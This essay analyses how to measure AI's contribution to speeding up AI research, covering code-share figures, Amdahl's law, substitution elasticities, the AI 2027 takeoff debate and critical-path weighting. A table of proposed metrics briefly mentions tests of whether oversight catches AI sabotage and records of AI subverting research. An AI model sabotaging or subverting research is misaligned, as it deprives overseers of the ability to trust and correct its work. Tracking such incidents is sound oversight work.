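# Bottleneck-weighted and counterfactual measures of AI's contribution to research

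## Why counting AI's output does not show how much AI speeds up research

Frontier AI companies use their own systems in the research that produces the next ones. Under the direction of human researchers, the systems write code, launch and monitor experiments, and sort through results. How much this speeds up research matters well outside the companies, because faster research could bring dangerous capabilities, along with useful ones, before safety work and public institutions have caught up. So far, companies have mostly published counts, especially the percentage of their code that AI writes. Such a count shows that the daily work of programming has changed, but not how much sooner the next advance arrives.

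AI can produce a lot of output without speeding up research much. In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speedup in its AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. By late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement (AI helping to design, train and debug its successors) a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That remark includes no number, so it does not settle whether the October measurement missed something or the laboratory changed in the meantime. But following a single project shows why the October finding is at least possible.

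### How an AI research project runs

Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. The team first has to decide that the idea deserves priority over others. Someone then designs a test, such as comparing two small models that differ only in their training data, and builds the code and datasets for it. The experiment runs on specialised processors, sometimes for a long time. Afterwards the team analyses the results, tells colleagues, and decides whether to drop the idea, repeat the test at a larger scale or put the change into the company's main training run. The research organisation Epoch AI divides the work into roughly these six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar but shorter list.

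AI is used more in some phases of research than in others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an account of AI use inside the company, uses Epoch AI's phases to classify the text that the company's coding agents produce. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps on its own.) In January 2026, most of the agents' work was code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and run monitoring had also grown, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. There are signs that this could change. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems sometimes outdid human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks.

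Projects need computing power mainly at the running stage. Experiment compute, which a company uses to test ideas rather than to train its final model, is scarce, and a project may have to wait for it even when its code is ready. According to OpenAI, capabilities advance when all the steps go right together, so a failure at any step can hold back the whole loop.

### What the published shares count

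An *output share* is the fraction of some countable product of research, such as lines of code merged into a company's codebase, that AI produced. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of the company's new code at 75% on 22 April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025. The figure covers new code across Google, much of which is unrelated to AI research, and counts code that AI generated and engineers then reviewed.

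OpenAI's figure is less precise. Its president, Greg Brockman, told an investors' conference that AI was writing roughly 80% of the company's code, but he has also said it is hard to know what percentage AI is not writing. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) cautions that the evidence on coding productivity is much more contested than the 80% figure suggests. Anthropic has reported an eightfold rise in code output, which measures growth, not the share of code AI writes. EconoTimes reports that the software company Sonar asked 1,149 technology professionals how much of their 2025 code AI had "generated or significantly assisted", and the average answer was 42%. Sonar's figure is lower than Google's even though its definition is broader, but it also covers a different group of people and an earlier period. The companies' figures are therefore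 not directly comparable.

The share of code that AI writes does not show how much it speeds up a team. A share *s* means that total output has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*) only if people write as much code as they did before. In that case, 75% means four times the code and 80% means five times. Suppose a team used to write 10,000 lines a month, and AI now writes 75% of its code. The team may still write 10,000 lines while AI adds 30,000, or it may write 2,500 and leave 7,500 to AI. In the second case, the team produces no more code than before, and any gain comes from what its members do with the hours they save.

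### Value, extra work and waiting

Even a correct count of extra code would not measure the code's value. A line in a script that someone runs once and deletes counts as much as a line that fixes a fault in a training run. Some output has negative value. According to Scientific American, DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, found that individual coders seemed more effective with AI, but that releases needed rolling back or patching more often as AI use rose.

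One remedy is to weight each contribution by the effort a person would have needed to produce it. Epoch AI did this for more than 7,500 pull requests, which are sets of changes submitted to a codebase. Three language models each estimated the working time from a request's description and a sample of the changed code, and Epoch AI took the median. This is better than counting lines, but each estimate considered only one request and could not account for the same code having already been written elsewhere. Epoch AI had to remove a few such duplicates using a rule based on their titles. Hours of effort also do not measure a contribution's value to the research.

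Weighting tasks by the effort they would take a person also overvalues work that nobody would have done without AI. When code takes less effort to write, people ask for more of it, such as another chart, a fifth variant of an experiment, or a tool that saves one person a few minutes a week. Some of this work is useful. But if a task would have taken a researcher ten hours, and no researcher would have spent that long on it, it is worth less than ten hours of a researcher's time, because without AI they would have been doing something more important. Valuing such work properly requires the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without AI with everything else the same, which logs of finished work don't contain.

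Even if every line of AI-written code were valuable and someone would have written it anyway, coding may not have been what was slowing the work down. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) discusses a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang of AI's effect on successive stages of software production, alongside the lack of any explosion in the number of new economics papers. Quartz (2026) gives the study's results for conversational assistants as 741% more lines of code, 65% more code submitted for review and 20% more finished releases. The researchers attribute the smaller gains at later stages to reviewing, integrating and releasing code, which still depend on people. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) describes a team at Google that found reviewing and integrating code had become the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole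 process.

The same pattern appears outside software. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and spending most of that time on more research. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Adding another hypothesis to the end of that backlog increases output but doesn't produce any result sooner.

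### OpenAI's account of its own research

In its September account, OpenAI publishes many counts and, unusually, warns against reading too much into them. By mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June the agents' total running time had been below the human total. Researchers were contributing code faster, and the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI writes that its data on code and experiments are "relatively easy to measure, but can be hard to interpret". One reason it gives is that, as automation proceeds, the tasks AI does worst take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. The other is that compute also limits progress. The rise in experiments is an example, since OpenAI's available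 compute also grew a great deal over the period, and more compute would allow more experiments with or without agents.

The company expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these metrics, and it bases its view that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" partly on its staff's impressions. It also reports that researchers used to wait for colleagues to help them troubleshoot experiments. Posts to one of the main internal support channels have since declined, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. This evidence is anecdotal, but it concerns a bottleneck that counting code does not measure, the time researchers spend stuck.

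OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (18 November 2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs still include lines of code and numbers of experiments. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the growth in lines of code per contributor would naively suggest that researchers had become eight times as productive, while experiments per researcher have almost levelled off. This could be because compute, or people's capacity to design and interpret experiments, now sets the limit, or because each experiment has become larger. The two counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

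OpenAI also estimates how often agents finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between August and mid-October, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Success rates are a closer measure of research progress than lines of code, but they depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate, and OpenAI warned that those choices may have changed between March and October. In response to a hypothetical question in the same report, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the agents. Researchers were guessing about working without agents, which they no longer do, but their answers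 address the counterfactual directly.

### The fourteen metrics of Chan and colleagues

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues listed fourteen metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers should track. The metrics cover the speed of AI research and human oversight of it, and none of them measures AI's share of output.

| Group | Metrics | Bearing on bottlenecks or on a world without AI |
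|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI's scores on research tasks; trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; gains in compute efficiency | The trials compare work with and without AI |
| Survey-based | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Staff estimate their own speedup |
| Operational | Researchers' use of time; defects in AI's output; incidents of AI subverting research | Time records show where human effort goes |
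| Organisational | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; distribution of compute; share of spending that goes to compute; lists of what AI may do without approval | Indirect signs only |

The trials are closest to a true counterfactual. Teams of people, teams of AI systems and mixed teams attempt the same tasks, and the difference in performance between people alone and people with AI measures what AI adds. Trials are expensive because they need skilled participants, and the tasks that suit them are usually shorter and better defined than real research. Staff surveys cost far less and can cover the whole job. Staff might estimate how many hours a week AI saves on a given task, or how much faster AI progress will go over the next six months because of AI tools. Chan and colleagues expect errors in both directions, since people may overrate a new tool and then underrate it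 once they are used to it. People may also leave out tasks that AI has taken over so completely that they no longer think of them as part of the job.

Records of researchers' time can hint at bottlenecks. If software shows that people have moved from writing code to checking AI's code, checking may be the new constraint, or the company may instead have changed its priorities. Software also doesn't record hours spent thinking about a problem away from the screen. None of the fourteen metrics shows which steps determined how long a project took.

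Compute efficiency tracks progress itself. If reaching a given benchmark score takes half as much computing power this year as last, efficiency has doubled. But it is hard to tell who or what deserves credit for the gain. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10¹⁵ computing operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The measured benefit of the same research idea grew about fourfold because the computation was thirty times larger. A company that buys more processors can therefore record large efficiency gains for which its researchers, AI or human, deserve no extra credit.

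### Task speedup, researcher uplift and acceleration of progress

Much of the confusion over AI's contribution comes from using the word "speedup" for three different quantities. *Task speedup* is how many times faster people do one kind of task with AI than without it. For example, when Pichai announced that AI generates 75% of Google's new code, he said that agents and engineers together had finished a complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier (TechSpot, *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*). Google picked this example, and it covers one kind of task.

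*Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output. If coding takes eight hours of a forty-hour week and AI makes it six times faster, the week's work takes about 33 hours, an uplift of 1.2. Uplift has two senses, which can differ greatly. A *serial* uplift of 2 means that AI helps as much as making every researcher do everything twice as fast, while a *parallel* uplift of 2 means that it helps as much as doubling the number of researchers. "Uplift" on its own means serial uplift.

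*Acceleration of progress* is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in a stated earlier period, whatever the cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. Six months later, AI was still writing only a quarter of Google's new code. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. A new research direction can evidently produce an acceleration of that size. *AI-attributable acceleration* is the part that would vanish if AI did none of the research work, and it may be anything from none of the total to nearly all of it.

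## How the steps AI cannot speed up limit the whole

Faster coding does little for a researcher who spends most of the week on other work, because the other work takes as long as before. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which comes from the design of computers with many processors. The law limits how much AI can speed up research as a whole by speeding up only some of its steps. That limit depends on the law's assumptions, and economists and AI forecasters disagree about how well those assumptions fit research.

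### Amdahl's law

In the 1960s Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM, doubted that connecting processors to share a job would bring the large gains many computer designers expected. Amdahl (1967) reported that about 40% of the instructions in production runs went on "data management housekeeping", which processors apparently had to do one step at a time. That share had hardly changed in ten years. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve it but was highly unlikely to cut it to a third. If housekeeping makes up 20% of a job, even a machine that does the other 80% instantly can finish the job only five times faster. Amdahl put the limit on the speedup at five to seven times.

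The 1967 paper contains no equations, but the rule is easy to derive. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a fraction *p* of that time goes on work that a new tool makes *s* times faster. The rest, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, and the faster part now takes *p*/*s*. The speedup of the whole job, *S*, is the old time divided by the new time:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero, so *S* can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*). Speeding up half of the work can at most double the overall pace, and speeding up 90% of it can at most raise it tenfold. Most of the gain also comes early. If coding is half of the work, making it eight times faster gives an overall speedup of 1.8, and making it eighty times faster gives only 1.98.

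The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that the job stays the same size. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected to the second assumption. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, his team ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial part of each took between 0.4% and 0.8% of the time, for which Amdahl's formula allows speedups of roughly 110 to 200. The team reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. Gustafson's explanation was that scientists use a larger machine to run a larger problem, with a finer grid or more time steps, so the parallel part grows while chores such as loading the program do not. He therefore compared the new machine's time with the time a single processor would need for the enlarged job. If the part that runs *s* times faster takes a fraction *q* of the time on the new machine, the single processor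 would need (1 − *q*) + *qs* times as long.

Researchers with coding agents also enlarge the job. If coding becomes eight times faster and someone still spends half the day on it, they produce in one day what would once have taken four and a half days. But this figure counts extra code as the hours it would have taken by hand, which overstates the value of work that nobody would have done without AI. Amdahl's figure of 1.8 is too low if the extra code has any use, because it counts only the code that the original job required.

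### How far extra code can make up for other work

Economists describe the value of such extra work with the elasticity of substitution, *e*, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares inputs at *e* = 0 to left and right shoes, because extra left shoes are useless. Kwa compares inputs with a high elasticity to butter and margarine, because either can readily replace the other. In July 2026 Kwa applied a standard economic formula to AI researchers' working time, divided into coding and everything else. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling assumptions and conclusion, but the formula is useful for showing how much the result depends on *e*.

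Let *b* be the share of time that a researcher spent coding before AI. Let *x* be the amount of code the researcher now produces and *y* the amount of other work, each as a multiple of its amount before AI. Total useful output, again relative to the time before AI, is

Y = (b·x^r + (1 − b)·y^r)^(1/r), where r = (e − 1)/e

Now suppose that AI makes coding *g* times faster and does nothing for the other work. A researcher who spends a share *t* of the time coding produces *x* = *gt*/*b* and *y* = (1 − *t*)/(1 − *b*). The value of *t* that makes *Y* as large as possible is

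t = b·g^(e − 1)/(b·g^(e − 1) + 1 − b)

Putting this back into the first equation gives the researcher uplift, *U*:

U = (b·g^(e − 1) + (1 − b))^(1/(e − 1))

At *e* = 0, this formula becomes 1/(*b*/*g* + 1 − *b*), which is Amdahl's law with *b* in place of *p* and *g* in place of *s*. As *e* approaches 1, it approaches *U* = *g*^*b*, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case. However fast coding becomes, uplift cannot exceed (1 − *b*)^(−1/(1 − *e*)) when the elasticity is below 1, but it has no ceiling when the elasticity is 1 or above.

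The table gives the results for a researcher who used to spend half the time coding and now codes eight times faster.

| Elasticity *e* | Uplift | Ceiling on uplift from faster coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Code produced, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2 | 11% | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4 | 26% | 4.2 times |
| 1 | 2.8 | None | 50% | 8 times |
| 2 | 4.5 | None | 89% | 14 times |

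If *e* is 0, AI has not doubled the researcher's output, and improving coding alone can at most double it. If *e* is 2, AI has already more than quadrupled it. Even a perfect measurement of the coding speedup would therefore not show whether a company had passed an uplift of 2. Kwa prefers to infer uplift from the growth in a company's code because the amount of code varies from row to row even more than uplift does.

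The value of *b*, the share of researchers' time that coding had taken, is also uncertain. Kwa uses one half because that is roughly the median of the values people call reasonable when asked. If *b* were one fifth, the same eightfold speedup would give an uplift of 1.2 at *e* = 0 and 2.4 at *e* = 2.

### Where the saved hours go

These results assume that researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful. At *e* = 0, a project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. A researcher who kept coding for 20 hours of a 40-hour week would gain nothing, because nobody would have time to design experiments around the extra code or interpret their results. The best split is about 4 hours of coding and 36 of everything else. At *e* = 2, it is about 36 hours of coding and 4 of everything else, because code now takes little time to write and can replace other work. A researcher might run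 ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. At *e* = 1, the best split does not change.

A company could therefore learn something about *e* from records of its researchers' time. If the share of time they spend coding falls as coding gets faster, *e* is probably below 1, and if the share rises, *e* is probably above 1. This works only if people divide their time sensibly. Kwa warns that they may not, since writing code with AI can be more fun than writing it by hand, and habit or company policy may also keep them coding.

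When *e* is below 1, each further improvement in coding matters less than the one before. Coding 1% faster raises a researcher's output by roughly 1% times the share of time the researcher still spends coding. At *e* = 0 in the example, that share is 11%, so the gain is about 0.11%. Making coding eighty times faster instead of eight would raise uplift from 1.8 to 2.0, whereas making all the other work one and a half times faster would raise it to 2.5. Researchers spend more of their day on the tasks AI does worst, as OpenAI has said of its own research, and further progress depends increasingly on those tasks.

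This shift can mislead anyone who applies Amdahl's law to a current survey. Suppose researchers report that they spend 11% of their time coding and that AI makes the coding eight times faster. Using 11% as *p* gives a speedup of 1.1, but the true speedup in this example is 1.8. Amdahl's formula needs the share of time that coding took before AI, which a company may no longer be able to observe. Gustafson's formula uses the current share and gives 1.8 here, but it overvalues any extra code.

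### Machines that take over research tasks

Coding is only one of the tasks that AI might take over. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a range of tasks, all of which people can do and some of which machines can do. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible, and it gives a task to a machine only if that is cheaper than paying a person. AI's effect on the rate of progress depends on how many of the tasks machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

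Jones measures bottlenecks with a parameter θ, where *e* = 1/(1 − θ). The main example uses θ = −1, so *e* is 0.5. Jones also associates Amdahl's law with θ = −1, although the law appears at *e* = 0 in the formula for researcher uplift. The values differ because Jones averages the speeds of a system's parts with the effort on each part held fixed. At *e* = 0.5, a researcher who keeps coding for half the day gets an uplift of 1.8 from eightfold faster coding, the same as under Amdahl's law. If the researcher moves some of that time to other work, the uplift rises to 2.2.

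In US and OECD figures, about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If machines accounted for that whole third and became infinitely productive at what they already do, progress would speed up by a factor of only 2.25. This comes from the same ceiling formula, (2/3)^(−2), with the share of spending in place of the share of time. The figure is too high for AI alone, because the third includes buildings, microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks, infinite intelligence would speed up progress by a factor of 1.44.

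Progress speeds up much more if machines also take over tasks that people do now. With infinitely productive machines, the speedup is limited to a factor of 4 if a quarter of the human tasks are automated, 9 if half are, and 225 if 90% are. A tenfold acceleration therefore requires AI to take over about half of what human researchers do, however intelligent it is. If AI takes over more, the machines can reach the same acceleration with lower productivity. With 60% of the human tasks automated, they must become about 100 times as productive as they are at the start, and with 80%, only about 10 times.

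Automating more tasks without improving the machines would also have a limited effect. In an example where machines start with half of the tasks and a third of the spending, giving them all the remaining tasks at their existing productivity speeds up progress by a factor of 2.25, the same as infinite intelligence without further automation.

Jones offers two kinds of evidence for strong bottlenecks. The first is a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. The study compared teams made up of different people, so applying its results to machines relies on an analogy. The second is historical. Inverting the matrix for a single large statistical analysis by hand would take Jones a lifetime, and a computer does it in a minute, yet economics has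 not sped up nearly as much. Charles Jones (2026) uses the same example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* and explains that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call tasks *weak links* when the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. Output then depends heavily on the scarcest task and stays finite even with an infinite supply of the others. They cite computing as evidence. A computer chip has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US private business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. When this elasticity is below 1, the price of an input that becomes very abundant falls faster than its quantity grows, so its share of income shrinks.

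Charles Jones and Tonetti also estimate what would have happened if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks. About 87% of the productivity growth in US private business up to 2023 would not have happened. They warn that their numbers are preliminary, and the estimate depends on an assumed elasticity of 0.3 and on ChatGPT's judgements about which tasks machines took over and when. Still, their estimate and Benjamin Jones's model both suggest that spreading machines to more tasks matters more than improving them at the tasks they already do.

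Under these models, AI research could still speed up quickly. Benjamin Jones expects that superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, but much less in fields that rely heavily on experiments. AI research is partly software design, but it also depends on experiments that need scarce computing power. The figure of one third is for research spending in general, and the share would be different for an AI company that spends heavily on processors.

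### Is AI 2027 a bet against Amdahl's law?

The sharpest argument over these limits concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly develop into superintelligence. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the reasoning behind the scenario's pace. They define four milestones and estimate a "progress multiplier" for each, which is how many times faster AI software would improve with that stage's AI than with no AI, if computing power hardly grew. Their median estimates for the three steps between the milestones are about 4, 19 and 95 years without AI's help. With that help, their median forecast for getting from the first milestone to the last is about one year.

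The last column of the table follows from Amdahl's law. It gives the largest share of the original work that could stay at its old speed if the multiplier is right.

| Milestone | Ability | Progress multiplier | Largest share at old speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding for AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and more cheaply | 5 | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and more cheaply | 25 | 4% |
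| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better than the best human AI researcher | 250 | 0.4% |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | 0.05% |

Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, argued that speedups this large are possible only if AI accelerates practically every detail of the work. Besides running experiments, people developing a model collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. Newman noted that Amdahl's law often starts to limit engineers at speedups as small as twofold, and described a 2,000-fold speedup as "pricing to perfection".

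Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for bottlenecks at the first milestone. They suppose that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but progress only about five times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments, analyse the results and decide what to try next. If coding took half of researchers' time, making it 100 times faster would give an overall speedup of just under 2 under Amdahl's law. Kokotajlo and Lifland get 5 by assuming that plentiful coding can partly make up for the slow steps. A company could give all its processors to its most urgent project for a while, because the code for the next experiment would be ready soon after the last one finished. It could also redesign experiments to be smaller, and its agents could find bugs in advance and stop failed runs early.

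They acknowledge that their figure of 5 is a guess, and they published a revised model in December 2025. But if we treat the multiplier as a researcher uplift, we can compare it with the economists' assumptions. With *b* = 0.5 and coding 100 times faster, an uplift of 5 requires an elasticity of about 0.7. Benjamin Jones's elasticity of 0.5 would give an uplift of 3.3, and the 0.3 that Charles Jones and Tonetti use would give 2.5. At this stage, then, the estimates differ by about a factor of two.

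It is far larger at the later milestones, where Newman's argument met a different reply. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who did not write the scenario, answered that each milestone refers to AI's weakest relevant skill, so a superhuman AI researcher has to outperform people at every task that would otherwise become the bottleneck. By definition, these systems are also 30 times faster than human researchers and 30 times as numerous. The discussion under Newman's post includes an example with 200 research activities, ten of which get little help from AI. If those ten make up 1% of the work, progress can speed up at most 100-fold. One reply was that AI systems only as good as people at those ten activities would still do them 30 times faster, which would raise the limit to 3,000-fold.

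Newman accepted the point about definitions in a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached each milestone. But Newman added that such broad definitions might delay the milestones themselves. If AI has to match people at everything before the multiplier of 25 applies, its weakest skill determines when the large speedup begins rather than its size. Until then, companies have systems that are excellent at some tasks and poor at others, and slow steps still limit what those systems can add. The superhuman coder is one such system, since its definition covers only engineering.

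Kokotajlo and Lifland's more basic objection is that Amdahl's law takes the amount of work as given, while a better researcher may need to do less of it. They imagine an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but does not speed up carrying them out, which takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to a factor of 2. But if a team normally runs ten experiments for each useful finding and better choices reduce this to two, findings arrive five times as often, even though each experiment takes as long as before.

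There is little evidence on how much better the choice of experiments could get. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, with a factor of 3.25 from choosing better experiments alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign of diminishing gains among the best human researchers, and infer that AI could eventually be at least 1,000 times better than them at choosing experiments. Greenblatt similarly reasoned that better judgement and perfect implementation could make experiments more than 100 times as useful for the same computing power. Both estimates are extrapolations from impressions of how much colleagues differ to systems far outside the human range.

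Newman doubted that progress is simply the number of experiments multiplied by their quality, because many other activities go into a model. Choosing experiments well is also an advanced skill, and Newman expected AI to acquire it well after learning to carry them out. In Charles Jones and Tonetti's terms, choosing experiments could be one more link in the chain, in which case even perfect choices would bring a limited gain. It could instead multiply the output of the whole chain, and then the slow steps would set no ceiling, because the team would go through them less often for each finding. OpenAI's agents still did little high-level planning in August 2026, so the company's rising counts of code and experiments are weak evidence about this possibility, especially since a team that chose its experiments much better might run fewer of them.

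## Measuring AI's share of a project's critical path

Amdahl's law assumes that the steps of a job follow one another, but in a research project some steps run side by side. One person can write the code while another prepares the data, and whoever finishes first has to wait. An hour saved by AI may bring the result forward by an hour or not at all, depending on the step. One way to allow for this is to count only AI's work on the *critical path*, the longest chain of dependent steps, which determines how long the project takes.

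### Slack and the longest chain

Morgan Walker of DuPont and James Kelley of Remington Rand developed the critical path method in the late 1950s. A planner lists a project's steps, estimates how long each will take, and notes which steps have to wait for which others. The planner then draws these as a graph, with arrows from each step to the ones that depend on it. The critical path is the route through this graph that takes the most time.

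To find the critical path, the planner first works forwards, starting each step as soon as everything it depends on has finished, which gives the earliest date the project can end. The planner then works backwards from that date to find the latest day each step could start without delaying the end. A step's *slack* is the difference between its latest and earliest start, and steps on the critical path have none.

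A hypothetical small AI research project begins with 5 days of design. Coding then takes 10 days while a colleague spends 8 days preparing the data. When both have finished, a training run takes 12 days, followed by 5 days of analysis and 3 days of review.

| Step | Days needed | Earliest start | Latest start | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 5 | Day 0 | Day 0 | 0 |
| Coding | 10 | Day 5 | Day 5 | 0 |
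| Data preparation | 8 | Day 5 | Day 7 | 2 days |
| Training run | 12 | Day 15 | Day 15 | 0 |
| Analysis | 5 | Day 27 | Day 27 | 0 |
| Review | 3 | Day 32 | Day 32 | 0 |

The project takes 35 days. Preparing the data in 2 days instead of 8 would not shorten it, because the training run would still have to wait for the code. Faster coding would shorten the project until coding takes 8 days. Below that, data preparation takes longer than coding, so the critical path runs through data preparation instead.

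If AI cuts coding from 10 days to 1, the project shortens by only 2 days, to 33. If AI also cuts data preparation from 8 days to 2, the project takes 27 days. The faster data preparation saves 6 days here but would have saved nothing on its own. This makes it hard to credit each step with its own saving, because the amount depends on the order in which the steps are counted. Faster coding saves 2 days if counted first and 8 days if counted second.

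Without AI, the project would have needed 31 days of labour, assuming one person does each step and nobody has to attend the training run. Coding and data preparation made up 18 of those days, so AI now does the steps that accounted for 58% of the original labour, but the project is only 1.3 times faster. Even if both steps took no time, the remaining steps would still take 25 days, and the speedup would be 1.4.

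### The old path and the new one

A company reporting AI's share of the critical path would have to say which path it meant. The steps that AI took over account for 10 of the 35 days (29%) on the path the project would have followed without AI, and 2 of the 27 days (7%) on the path it actually followed. The share is smaller on the actual path because AI works quickly, so coding is no longer on that path and data preparation is on it but takes little time.

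The table compares this case with three others. In the last, AI also does the design, analysis and review, each in one day.

| What AI does | Project length | Speedup | AI's share of old path | AI's share of new path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes at human speed | 35 days | None | 29% | 29% |
| Codes in 1 day | 33 days | 1.06 | 29% | 0% |
| Codes in 1 day and prepares data in 2 | 27 days | 1.3 | 29% | 7% |
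| Does everything except the training run | 17 days | 2.1 | 66% | 29% |

AI's share of the new path is 29% both when AI saves no time and when it makes the project twice as fast. A rule that applied above a certain share of the new path could therefore apply to slow AI but not to fast AI. The new path is still useful for showing where more time could be saved. In the third case, making AI's two steps instantaneous would save only another 2 days.

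The share of the old path is easier to interpret. By Amdahl's law, a share of 29% means that AI's help with those steps can make the project at most 1.4 times faster. But this is only an upper limit, and the share is the same in the first three rows although the project takes 35, 33 and 27 days. The share of the old path is also harder to measure. A company can try to reconstruct the new path from its records, but the old path is counterfactual, so somebody has to estimate how long each step would have taken without AI. Those estimates would be enough to calculate the time saved directly, which in the third row is 8 days out of 35, or 23%.

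### Weighting each step by a small improvement

A step can be weighted by how much a small improvement in it would speed up the whole project, rather than by whether it is on the critical path. In the project without AI, making coding 1% faster saves 0.1 days out of 35, or 0.29%, so coding has a weight of 0.29, equal to its share of the path. Data preparation has a weight of zero because making it slightly faster would not shorten the project.

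Economists have a similar rule for whole economies, known as Hulten's theorem after a 1978 paper by Charles Hulten:

d log Y = Σ λᵢ · d log Aᵢ

Here *Y* is total output, *Aᵢ* is the productivity of producer *i*, λᵢ is that producer's sales divided by GDP, and "d log" means a small proportional change. If oil sales are 2% of GDP and oil producers become 1% less efficient, total output falls by 0.02%. For small changes in a perfectly competitive economy, the effect of a given productivity change depends only on the producer's sales as a share of GDP, not on supply chains or how easily buyers can find substitutes (Baqaee, 2025, *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*).

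For an AI company, the corresponding weight would be each activity's share of research costs. If debugging took 10% of the research budget and AI made it 5% more productive, research as a whole would become 0.5% more productive. The company could calculate this from its accounts, without a graph of dependent steps. But the calculation assumes that the company already divides its money well, so that an extra dollar would help research equally wherever it was spent. It also leaves out anything that has no price inside the company, such as a week spent waiting for a colleague's decision.

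The rule is unreliable for large changes, such as AI's effect on coding. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares Walmart with electricity production, each with sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. A large loss of productivity in electricity production would do far more damage than the same proportional loss at Walmart, though Hulten's theorem implies the damage would be equal. When something essential becomes scarce, buyers spend more on it and its weight rises. Oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, and according to Baqaee, the original weight would have understated the impact of the oil shocks about threefold.

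Large improvements lead to the opposite error if the inputs are poor substitutes. The researcher used to spend half the day coding and now codes eight times faster, so keeping the weight of coding at one half gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8. This is correct only if the elasticity of substitution is 1. If the elasticity is 0, the true uplift is 1.8, and coding now takes up 11% of the day. Using that new share as the weight gives an uplift of only 1.3. Baqaee and Farhi correct the rule by accounting for how much the weights have changed. Averaging the old and new weights has roughly the same effect and gives 1.9.

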